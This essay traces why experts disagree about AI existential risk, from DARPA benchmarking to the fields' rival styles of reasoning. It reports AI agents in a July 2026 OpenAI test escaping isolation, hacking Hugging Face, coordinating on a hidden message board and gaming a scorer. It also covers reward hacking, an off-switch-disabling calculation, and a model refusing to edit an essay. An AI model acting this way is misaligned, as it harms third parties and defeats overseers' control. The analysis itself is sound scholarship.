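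Many researchers complained at first that the frequent tests made them feel as if they were back in kindergarten, but Liberman thinks the method served them well. Newcomers could enter the field easily because the task and the data were ready for them, and DARPA could show steady progress to whoever approved its budget, even in years without a successful product. The agency was more interested in usable components than in building a mind. Wayne writes in *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* that one aim was component technology that the military could combine or adapt as needed.

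*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits DARPA's money and authority with making benchmarking the norm throughout AI and helping to move the field from hand-written rules to machine learning. Critics of benchmarking think it also made the field narrower. Koch and Peterson, cited in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), point to several approaches that faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. They attribute this partly to benchmarks, which suit deep learning because its scores rise reliably as the models get bigger. Benchmark rankings can also be unreliable because, according to *Position* (2026), chance differences between training runs can be larger than the improvement a paper reports.

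Still, the small improvements added up over several decades, turning speech recognition and machine translation into usable products without the major breakthrough that many well-informed people had expected to be necessary. But a benchmark needs examples with known answers, and there are no past takeovers by advanced AI on which to test theories of existential risk. A researcher who spent 1995 thinking about whether people could control machines more capable than themselves would therefore have had no score to report at the end of the year.

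### What the internet added

Before the internet, training data was hard to find. IBM's speech group got its best collection of English text, about 100 million words, from legal documents the company had transcribed while defending itself in an antitrust case. From the late 1990s, commercial websites collected far more data just by operating. Each time someone chose the third search result over the first, or marked an email as spam, the company gained another example with an answer attached. Film ratings and book purchases provided similar data for recommendation systems.

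The websites also made accurate predictions worth money, most directly in advertising. When advertisers pay only for clicks, the expected income from showing an ad is the bid multiplied by the probability of a click. Suppose one advertiser bids $2.00 for a click and another bids $0.50, and a user has a 1% chance of clicking on the first ad and a 5% chance of clicking on the second. Showing the first ad earns 2 cents on average and showing the second earns 2.5 cents, so the site should show the second. A program that estimates both chances at 2% will pick the first and lose half a cent on average. Over billions of page views, such small errors cost a lot of money, so companies were willing to pay well for people who could reduce them.

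In 2006 Netflix turned one of its own problems, predicting film ratings, into a public competition. It released about 100 million ratings and offered $1 million to the first team that could predict ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. A team won the prize in 2009. The work took great skill in statistics but did not require an opinion about whether machines would one day think.

An academic speech researcher could now move to an internet company and continue much the same work. Ciprian Chelba, who wrote his thesis under Jelinek, was on Google's research team when Jelinek died. His *Remembering Fred Jelinek* (2010) describes Jelinek as a teacher and colleague to many people at Google. Work on products also rewarded researchers for setting the hardest problems aside. *Human Language Technology*, the abstract of a 2013 talk, attributes the success of systems such as Apple's Siri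 to the decision to stop worrying about the hardest sentences and handle most ordinary language.

The internet business changed what AI researchers had to believe, or at least claim. AI's early leaders depended on a few rich sponsors and, Haigh writes, had to persuade them that spectacular success was close, so optimism about general intelligence was practically a job requirement. Someone who ranked search results in 2005 could show an employer that income had gone up, without mentioning general intelligence. Researchers could now spend a whole career without forming a view on the subject, and could be experts on machine learning without ever having studied the arguments about advanced AI.

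The internet business was not the only cause. In 1983, when the expert-systems boom was only beginning, McCarthy had already complained in his *First AAAI presidential message* that AI had too little basic research for the amount of applied work. People in industry could still think about human-level AI, though the internet business made the question optional. Brooks, for example, co-founded a company that sold millions of robotic vacuum cleaners, and one of Hinton's students brought neural networks to Google, which soon used them for speech recognition on Android phones.

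### Dissenters and the Asilomar panel

Some researchers wanted the field to return to its old aim. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, published in AI Magazine in 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, argued that true human-level AI would be able to do most of the tasks people do for pay. He proposed measuring progress by the share of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. He wanted engineers to build general systems that could learn a job much as a person does, rather than a separate program for every job. In *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts*, Brachman (2006) urged the field to return to its original mission and combine its separate components into whole systems.

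Others who objected to the fragmentation started their own meetings, including a first conference on artificial general intelligence in Memphis in 2008, which added another specialised meeting to a divided field. They also lacked a benchmark. Participants in a later workshop concluded that human intelligence was too varied to measure comprehensively and in detail, and settled for Nilsson's proposal as a rough common goal.

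AAAI took up the long-term questions itself in 2008, when its president, Eric Horvitz, convened a panel of leading AI researchers to report on "the myths and potential realities of anxieties" about the distant future. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the dangers of recombinant DNA in 1975. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own experiments because their field was moving so fast. The AI researchers felt no such pressure and openly called their field's pace somewhat disappointing.

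*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) is an interim report on the panel's discussions. The panel was sceptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and about a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. One subgroup suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to shorter-term challenges. Another subgroup discussed some of these challenges, including privacy and the possibility that criminals or hostile governments would use AI to build malware that studies its victims. A third worked on legal and ethical questions, such as who is liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake.

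The panel still agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", since technical work on the idea would probably show how likely it was. This is hard to reconcile with the plan to reassure the public, because it is hard to know that an event is unlikely before defining it. The interim report also describes the panel's scepticism without giving the arguments behind it, so people who feared a loss of control could learn that leading researchers disagreed with them but could not check the reasoning.

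About five years later, Bart Selman, the panel's other chair, described a change of mood among a good fraction of AI researchers. In *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalls that the warnings in 2009 came from outside AI and seemed too alarmist. He attributes the change mainly to progress within the field, where machine perception was finally starting to work.

### Why a disagreement can last

The sociologist Richard Whitley developed a theory that helps to explain this. In *Changes in the social and intellectual organisation of the sciences*, Whitley (1977) argued that sociologists should study how particular social arrangements lead to particular kinds of knowledge. His later book, *The Intellectual and Social Organization of the Sciences*, treats a science as an organisation in which people work for a reputation among their colleagues, and compares the sciences on two main points.

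Whitley's first point is how much researchers depend on one another. They depend heavily on their colleagues when they must build on shared results and methods and convince a wide circle of people that their problem matters. His second point is how uncertain the work itself is. Uncertainty is low when researchers agree on which problems to solve and how to recognise a solution, and high when rival schools each have their own answers.

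In a speech benchmark of the 1990s, dependence was high and uncertainty was low, because everyone used the same data and a team could not explain away a bad score. Between subfields, roughly the reverse was true. A vision researcher in 2005 needed the approval of reviewers who knew about vision. If a philosopher claimed that advanced AI would escape human control, the researcher could ignore the claim without losing a paper, a grant or a promotion. Likewise, people who wrote about the distant future of AI did not need the approval of those who built learning systems, and could leave their technical objections unanswered. Two groups in this position can disagree for decades without either having reasoned badly, because neither is penalized for failing to reply.

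The dispute over neural networks is a good test of this idea because it ended. For years, mainstream AI researchers could leave the approach, then known as connectionism, out of their textbooks while its supporters worked elsewhere. Then, in 2012, Hinton and two students entered a program called AlexNet in ImageNet, a competition in recognising the contents of photographs. It easily beat programs that specialists had refined for years. The specialists had accepted the competition's data and scoring before they knew who would win, so they could not easily dismiss the result. The competition helped settle a dispute that the separation between fields had prolonged, but there is no equivalent competition for the dispute about existential risk.

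### What happened when the fields came back together

AlexNet's success drew the subfields towards the same methods, and large pretrained models brought them closer. Engineers train such a model once on an enormous collection of text, images or other data, then adapt it to many tasks. Most of these models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 for translation and others soon applied to images and sound. Senator, in *Implications for AI Research*, attributes the present boom mostly to large language models and related models for tasks such as computer vision. Specialists in translation, vision and robotics now share many methods, and most are happy to call their work AI again.

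If the split between fields were the main reason experts still disagree, the disagreement should have shrunk as the fields reunited. The AI Impacts surveys show no sign of this up to 2024. But they began only in 2016, when deep learning had already spread through most of the subfields, so nobody knows how wide the range of estimates was before then. The closest thing to an earlier measurement is the AAAI panel, where scepticism prevailed. Compared with that panel, AI researchers disagree more than they did in 2009, though the comparison is rough because the panel was small and a summary of its findings may hide dissent.

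This is compatible with Whitley's theory if we consider what researchers now share. They use the same models and the same tests of what the models can do, but they have no agreed way to judge whether a much more capable system would stay under control. The theory would then predict growing agreement about capabilities and lasting disagreement about danger. The forecasts in the previous section fit this fairly well, since experts and superforecasters nearly agreed about AI's software skills in the near future but not about extinction.

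This is weak support, however. Most superforecasters are not AI researchers, so the comparison shows little about the reunited subfields. A simpler explanation is that any two groups agree more easily about something they can measure within months. A better test would follow researchers from several subfields as they adopted the same models and check whether their estimates of the danger converged. Any version of the theory also has trouble explaining why Hinton and LeCun still disagree, since they belonged to the same small community long before the reunification.

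Reunification may have had more effect on whose warnings AI researchers have to answer. In 2009 the panel could describe loss of control as a worry of lay people, futurists and novelists. Almost every AI researcher now uses Hinton's methods, so when he raises the same worry, colleagues who disagree can hardly object that he doesn't understand the technology. LeCun has to answer him with an argument about how engineers will make advanced AI safe, and no existing benchmark could show which of them is right.

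## How do different fields reason about the same risk?

No benchmark settles whether people could control advanced AI, so researchers rely on the kinds of evidence they trust in their daily work. People who train language models have seen many clever predictions fail when first tested, so they learn to distrust conclusions that no experiment supports. Philosophers and mathematicians often accept a conclusion about something nobody has observed if the premises are plausible and each step follows.

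In *More Is Different for AI*, Steinhardt (2022), a machine learning researcher, contrasts what he calls the engineering and philosophical approaches. People who take the engineering approach start from existing and past systems and look for faults that already do serious harm, or that are minor now but likely to get worse. Those who take the philosophical approach start from systems far more capable than any that exist. They are willing to use thought experiments that would be implausible for current systems, and they reason about abstractions without knowing many of the details.

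Engineers and philosophers sometimes agree about a risk for different reasons. Both expect trouble from AI systems whose objectives don't match what people want. Engineers base this on cases like Facebook's recommender system, while philosophers rely on conceptual arguments, such as those in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and are more inclined to see a threat to humanity's existence. They differ more over systems that face situations unlike their training data. An engineer would consider it a serious fault if a self-driving car misread an unusual junction. A philosopher may expect more data to fix that, and worry instead about situations in which people could not supply the right answer even in principle, such as judging a plan too complicated for anyone to check.

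Steinhardt began closer to the engineers but became dissatisfied with both sides. He argues that machine-learning systems have repeatedly changed in kind as they grew, so engineers who take their field's history seriously should expect more surprises. Some dangerous failures may be absent from every existing system and then appear too quickly for anyone to fix them in time. But he thinks philosophers underrate data, because well-chosen experiments on current systems can reveal a lot about later ones. His case for thought experiments is weaker than his case for expecting surprises, because past surprises show that extrapolation can fail but not that thought experiments would have predicted them.

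His contrast also leaves out security researchers, economists and ethicists, who have evidence about attackers, markets and institutions. Much of the argument over advanced AI is about how far that evidence applies.

### Why theorists expect different goals to lead to the same means

AI safety theorists rely heavily on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. The claim does not predict a catastrophe by itself. A theorist who wants to get from there to human extinction or a permanent loss of control needs roughly five premises:

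1. Advanced AI systems will be agents, which choose their actions according to how well those actions serve some goal, over long periods and across many kinds of task.
2. Some means are useful for almost any goal. An agent can't finish its work after someone switches it off, and it can usually do more with extra money, computing power, access and information.
3. A capable enough agent will recognise these means and be able to obtain them even if people resist.
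4. Its goal will leave out things people care about, or give them too little weight, because developers don't know how to instil a goal precisely.
5. People use the same resources and can interfere with the agent, so it will have a reason to take control away from them, and they will not get it back.

A small calculation shows why theorists find the premise about useful means convincing. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing its task if nobody interrupts it, but there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off first. Its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If it disables the switch, nobody can interrupt it, but the effort lowers the 90% to 88%. An agent that cares only about finishing will disable the switch, because 88% is better than 72%. The calculation is the same whether the task is curing a disease or making paper clips.

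If developers have trained the agent to treat disabling the switch as worse than losing 16 percentage points from its chance of success, it leaves the switch alone. Instrumental convergence therefore gives the agent a reason to resist, but a strong enough objection to disabling the switch can outweigh it. The calculation doesn't show whether developers can reliably train such an objection into a system more capable than themselves, which is a question about alignment.

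Bostrom's best-known illustration is an AI that is told to make as many paper clips as possible and turns the earth, and then parts of space, into paper clip factories. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* quotes his warning from 2003: "We need to be careful about what we wish for from a superintelligence". The goal is deliberately silly, and people die because they are in the way, not because the machine hates them.

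Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told Gulf News that such arguments are "sci-fi" and help the leading labs recruit certain kinds of people. He may be right about the recruiting, but that doesn't show that any of their premises is false. Applied engineers usually object that the systems they know are not agents with lasting goals, since a language model answers a prompt and stops. Social scientists are more likely to doubt that an agent could get what it needs, because banks, governments and rival AI systems would stand in its way.

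Theorists reply to the engineers that companies are turning models into agents on purpose, because customers will pay for a system that works on a long task without supervision and will pay less for one that gives up easily. They reply to the social scientists that an agent may not need to overcome every institution if people keep giving it more access because it is useful.

Because the argument needs all five premises, moderate differences over each one produce very different conclusions. A researcher who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets about a 33% chance that all five hold. At 95% per premise the result is 77%, and at 50% it is 3%. Three people with these estimates could have read the same papers and doubted the same steps. Theorists fairly object that splitting any argument into enough steps makes its conclusion look unlikely. The calculation also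 leaves out the risk of people using AI as a weapon.

### Faults that engineers can find and fix

Engineers who build AI products mostly treat them as tools, the view Field found in one of his two clusters of experts. Their strongest argument comes from AI's history. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, writes that modern AI has progressed largely through "performance-driven iteration" and trial and error, without the theoretical understanding that usually comes before a reliable technology. If theory was a poor guide to which methods would work, engineers have little reason to trust a theory about how unbuilt systems will behave.

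When a fault has actually occurred, engineers can also reproduce it, look for the cause, change the system and test it again. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's account of the July break-in, includes an older example from a boat-racing game. An AI agent that earned points by hitting targets learned to hit the same few over and over, and never finished the race. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. An engineer would say the designers chose a bad score and should choose a better one, while a theorist would see a harmless case of a system whose goal left out what people cared about. Both descriptions are correct, and they differ only in what they suggest about more capable systems.

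Theorists and many security researchers, like Hinton in his dispute with LeCun, doubt that people will notice every serious fault and survive it. OpenAI's experience gives them some support. Most reward hacks are still simple shortcuts, such as finding the answers on a public website, but the company reports that they have become more complex as its models have improved, despite its heavy investment in finding and fixing them. In one case, an agent asked to recreate a software package obtained the original and submitted a copy, after questioning in its written reasoning whether this was allowed. If developers correct only the cheating they detect, the hardest cases to detect will remain.

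Engineers can answer that detection methods improve too, and that nobody can repair a fault without knowing what it is. They can add that companies test models before release so that failures happen where they can do no harm, though this argument depends on the tests being safe.

### What security researchers assume about attackers

Most engineers want to know how often a system fails in ordinary use, while security researchers assume that someone is looking for ways to make it fail. Suppose a filter blocks 99.99% of dangerous requests. That is excellent protection for a person who makes one by accident. But an attacker whose program tries 10,000 independent variations has a 63% chance of getting at least one past the filter, and can then reuse and share it.

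A security researcher asks what a system can reach, who can give it instructions, and what still protects everyone else after one barrier fails. This approach makes the theorists' questions about goals less important. If a model could steal medical records, the hospital needs much the same protection whether a criminal told the model to steal them or the theft was a side effect of another task.

The security expert Bruce Schneier takes this reasoning further than many of his colleagues would. His Foreign Policy essay *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier, 2026) compares AI systems to genies that grant a wish in a way the person did not want. He argues that more careful wording will never remove the problem, because human language always leaves something out of an instruction. He also considers it futile to restrict models, control exports or pause research, because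 most such measures apply in only one country, many don't reach models that people run on their own computers, and any American technical lead is now only a few months. He concludes that defenders need the best AI available, and that the US government should make clear it will not ban models with advanced cyber capabilities.

Safety theorists accept much of what Schneier says about instructions but reject his remedy, because if AI systems behave like genies, so will the one guarding the network. Supporters of regulation can also point out that a lead of a few months is worth having if software companies use it to repair their most dangerous weaknesses. Schneier replies that restrictions also hold back defensive research. He mentions that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, refused to edit his essay because of its subject and passed the job to a less capable model.

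Thinking like a security researcher doesn't necessarily lead to a high estimate of existential risk. Schneier expects attacks by AI to become normal and recommends better defence. Guerrero-Saade, who also works in security, finds the extinction scenarios childish.

### Why economists expect a slower change

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), written by two computer scientists, is the best-known version of the economists' case. It describes current AI as a normal technology, predicts that AI will remain one for the foreseeable future, and recommends treating it as one. Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they don't mean that AI is unimportant. They object to treating it as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent.

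*AI as Normal Technology* borrows from the study of how innovations spread. Narayanan's slides of the same title divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. A language model is an example of an invention, which a company then turns into a product, such as a code editor. Individuals start using the product to make simple apps, and much later, people and organisations change their habits to suit it. A high score on a test of the model doesn't show that the product is useful, and customers can take years to reorganise their work around a useful product. O'Reilly, summarising the idea after an interview with Narayanan, concludes that adoption sets the pace of technological change, and that economic conditions, infrastructure and people's need to adapt all slow adoption.

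In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives companies, institutions and governments many opportunities to intervene. They think this would hold even if AI systems learned to improve themselves, because many limits on a system's power lie outside it. A bank's payment software, for example, can move only as much money as the bank authorises, however intelligent it becomes.

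Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient, and they warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make matters worse if AI turned out to be normal, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply by oliviahelens on Substack. oliviahelens concedes that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but thinks the more important question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Both sides could be right about their own question, since a slow change can still be enormous.

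Safety theorists object more directly that a system may cause harm before it is deployed. Hospitals and banks may take twenty years to adopt a system, but that caution wouldn't protect them from one that breaks into their computers from a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that running an agent on a computer with a route to the internet is already a kind of deployment, and that better isolation is one of the outside limits they recommend. Their thesis would survive, but it would have to cover what AI companies do inside their own laboratories, and regulators would have to pay more attention to development than the original version suggests.

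### Who owns the system, and who is harmed

AI ethics researchers ask who owns a system, who decided to use it and who suffers when it goes wrong. Suppose a benefits office buys a program to detect fraud, and it wrongly flags 5% of 100,000 honest claimants. An engineer might spend a year reducing the error rate to 4%, which would spare 1,000 claimants. An ethicist would ask why the office stops payments before anyone has checked the accusation, and whether claimants can learn the reason and appeal. If the office kept paying during the investigation, it would do far less harm to the other 4,000 claimants without changing the program.

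On this view, much of the danger of an AI system comes from the arrangements around it. Ethicists therefore distrust stories in which AI turns against humanity, because these shift attention from the company to the machine it built. Sarah Myers West's complaint that the extinction warnings were mostly rhetoric reflects this distrust. In its strongest form, the ethicists' argument extends to advanced AI, because a society that can't hold a company accountable for a faulty fraud detector is unlikely to control that company once it owns something far more powerful.

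Ethicists agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that deployment matters, but they are less confident that institutions adapt well on their own. They would expect a benefits office to change its procedures after lawsuits, protests or new laws, and the delay harms the people the office has wrongly accused.

Theorists object to the assumption that somebody always remains in control. A court can punish a company after a disaster only if the court still has some power. An ethicist can reply that any loss of control would begin with a company's decision to build or run a system, which a government could have forbidden. Many theorists would agree, so the two groups are closer on this point than their usual arguments suggest, though they may not notice if they rarely write papers together.

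### One break-in, read five ways

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, on computers that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. OpenAI reports that the models reached the internet anyway and broke into parts of its own research systems and of Hugging Face's. A research model OpenAI had not intended to release did most of this.

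OpenAI asked METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the safety organisation Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make the automated scorer accept a cheat. Judging by their written reasoning, the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack did not improve their results, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to get around.

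Nobody has surveyed the five fields about this incident. The people and organisations named below published their views, while the unnamed theorist, engineer, security researcher, economist and ethicist illustrate how people in their fields usually reason.

A theorist would stress OpenAI's finding that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access, information and credentials that might help the group. Nobody had asked them to, and instrumental convergence predicts that agents will seek such means. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, writing in a personal capacity. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* acknowledges that the AI was, in a sense, only doing what it was told, but argues that people who deny it was a misaligned AI going rogue miss the point.

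However, the incident is only partial evidence for instrumental convergence. Nearly all the agents were trying to pass the same evaluation, so their behaviour doesn't show that agents with very different goals seek the same things. Some also risked or ended their own runs to gather information for the others, although the simplest version of the argument predicts that an agent will try to keep itself running. A theorist can reply that the sacrifice served the group's goal. That may be right, but a theory that explains both self-preservation and self-sacrifice can be tested only if it predicts which to expect.

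An engineer would start with the impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The obvious fix is to let an agent report that a task can't be done and to stop rewarding it for searching where it isn't allowed. LeCun blamed the test design, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) was more forgiving and could see how a company might overlook a tiny share of its agents leaving each other messages. The contents list of OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) includes the claim that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe.

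Wijk and colleagues found that many agents understood that the attack was outside their instructions and unethical but joined anyway, so a design fault doesn't fully explain what they did. The investigators estimate that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was gathering pace quickly took part. At least one agent refused because it judged the plan malicious, according to a passage quoted in a comment on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. An engineer could take the refusal as a sign that training can make an agent object strongly enough to refuse, while a theorist would point to the hundreds that joined.

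The same finding weakens Schneier's explanation, which he wrote before the investigators published. He thought the model had gone looking for the answers because it "didn't understand the difference" between solving the problem and stealing a solution. If agents recognised that they were out of bounds, clearer instructions would probably not have been enough. But his main argument depends only on the containment having failed. He also stresses that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to analyse the attack because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict such uses of their best models.

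Other people in security drew different lessons. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that the testing was "totally normal" and that the change was in how capable the models were. He expects people to look back on the incident as a turning point in AI safety. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, published by Recorded Future, which sells security intelligence, warns against inflated claims and agrees that security leaders should be on alert, "but not for the reasons OpenAI suggests".

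An economist would note that the known damage was limited and that institutions reacted. Hugging Face detected the break-in and disclosed it within days, and OpenAI delayed some of its training and tightened its security. This looks like the adaptation that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But the model had no customers at the time, so slow adoption protected nobody. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, titled its commentary *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), using a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. He called such accidents "normal" because he argued that complex, tightly connected systems are bound to have serious ones.

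An ethicist would begin with what OpenAI knew before July. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs or failed to act on them. Hugging Face had never agreed to take part in the test. The ethicist would infer that calling the agents "rogue" is convenient for a company that chose to run them with reduced safeguards.

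An ethicist would also ask who controlled the investigation. OpenAI limited it mainly to the week of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators took no payment and wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. But their remit did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, which is the question an ethicist would most want an outsider to answer.

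Experts can draw different conclusions from the fact that safeguards were reduced. An engineer can say that the test conditions were unusual, so the behaviour is a poor guide to how products behave in normal use. A theorist can say that the conditions revealed what the models do when little restrains them. For an ethicist, the important point is that a person at OpenAI chose those conditions.

More detailed investigations could settle some of this. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies address the causes. An engineer and a theorist could agree in advance on what each answer would mean. OpenAI has made the last question harder to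 answer by strengthening isolation, monitoring and alignment training at the same time. If its next models behave well, outsiders may struggle to tell whether the models themselves have changed or are only being contained and monitored better.

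## Who works on long-term risk, who on present harms, and how separate are they?

The theorist and the ethicist who interpreted the Hugging Face break-in differently would probably also have trained in different places, attended different conferences and relied on different grants. Most people who focus mainly on long-term risk belong to the AI safety community, and most who study the social effects of deployed systems belong to AI ethics. If the two communities rarely meet, their separation may partly explain why experts disagree.

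### How people come to work on AI safety

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to warnings about extinction by the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and four colleagues, turned these warnings into a list of engineering problems, including reward hacking and how to supervise a system when nobody has time to check all its work. A researcher could study either of these problems without having an opinion about extinction.

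Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, give the closest account of how the AI safety community grew. They call it an epistemic community, meaning a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. They studied its web forums and careers advice, its forecasting, its technical research, and its prize competitions. Their paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about how to do the most good. The student decides to make a career of AI risk, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading forum posts about how to make them safer.

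Much of the money came from donors influenced by effective altruism. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's grant-making body, supported many of the community's organisations and projects. The fund closed when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community carried on. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is another large backer and also helped pay for the AI Impacts surveys. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a Coefficient Giving employee, describes a team there that tries to get more talented people working to prevent global catastrophes. The team has funded the research training programme MATS, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, university groups and many workshops.

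Ahmed and colleagues criticize this community. Their paper appeared in a special issue on AI and power, and Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the consolidation of power* quotes its complaint that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what computer scientists can publish. But insiders describe the community's recruitment much as these critics do. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* lists careers advice, student groups, shared offices and podcasts among the ways into the field, and credits good university groups with drastically increasing the number of students who enter it.

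These routes make selection effects likely. A student who finds *Superintelligence* unconvincing will probably leave the reading group after a few weeks and not go on to become an AI safety researcher.

The community also did much of its early work outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that it avoided academia's problems this way but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. One of those strengths may be that researchers must satisfy reviewers who don't share their assumptions, which in Whitley's theory forces researchers to answer one another.

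### The less studied history of AI ethics

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) write in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that the field of AI ethics has not been studied as closely as AI safety, so its history is less completely documented.

Roytburg and Miller trace AI ethics to applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. Computer scientists joined the field as companies and public bodies began to use machine learning to judge people. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which showed that commercial programs that identify a person's gender from a photograph were much less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The field's two main conferences, AIES (on AI, ethics and society) and FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency), began that year. By July 2025 they had published 1,770 papers.

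Most people seem to enter AI ethics through university departments, including law, sociology and philosophy as well as computer science. Foundations and companies have also paid for some of the work. Google employed Gebru until 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with money from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, among others.

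It is hard to compare the communities fairly without a close study of AI ethics. The account by Ahmed and colleagues can make AI safety look like a movement and AI ethics look like ordinary scholarship by comparison. A sociologist who spent a year with regular FAccT attendees might well find that they also share moral convictions and firm ideas about whose work counts as serious.

### How much AI research is about safety?

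The size of the AI safety field depends heavily on how the field is defined. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition under which a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. This definition would include nearly all of AI ethics, but they find that it conflicts with how many AI safety researchers and organisations talk about their own work.

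The latest count uses a much narrower definition of safety. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a LessWrong post from 2026, covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model sorted the papers into four classes based on their titles and abstracts. The safety class covers work on frontier models and misalignment, while ethics and fairness have a separate class. Safety accounted for 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 (nine papers), 1.5% in 2023 and 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers). The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which is still to come.

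The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University uses a broader definition and finds a smaller share. It counts research on making AI systems do their job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes work on bias and explainability, but usually not policy research or philosophical arguments about what fairness is. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 such articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research.

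A rough estimate from newer figures puts safety's share of AI research at just under 3%. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, or roughly 10% of AI research, which implies about two million AI articles.

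The broader definition gives a smaller share largely because ETO compares safety with a much larger body of work. Its two million articles include many that apply AI to medicine and other subjects, and their authors had little reason to write about safety. The conference count covers people who design learning systems and includes two more years of rapid growth.

Even under the narrow definition, few papers deal directly with an AI system that turns against people. Of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019, 657 are about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and 584 are about adversarial robustness or red-teaming, in which researchers try to make a system fail. Only 34 are about scheming and deception, and nine are about controlling a model that may be working against its users.

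Many of these authors probably never belonged to the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the post's list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with full text available did, or 16%. The search misses an estimated 10% of links to organisations, far too few to explain the fall. However, the count covers only conference papers, and the community's members also publish many preprints, reports and blog posts.

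### Who writes papers with whom?

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the separation between safety and ethics research. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, including the three above, AIES, FAccT and several on language processing. They searched these for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias", and found at least one keyword in 11,831 papers. Many of these were irrelevant, so they used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts and discard papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

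The remaining 6,442 papers had 20,690 authors. A paper with keywords from only one list counted as pure safety (2,874 papers) or pure ethics (2,959). The other 609 had keywords from both and counted as mixed. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors the same way, by adding up their papers' scores.

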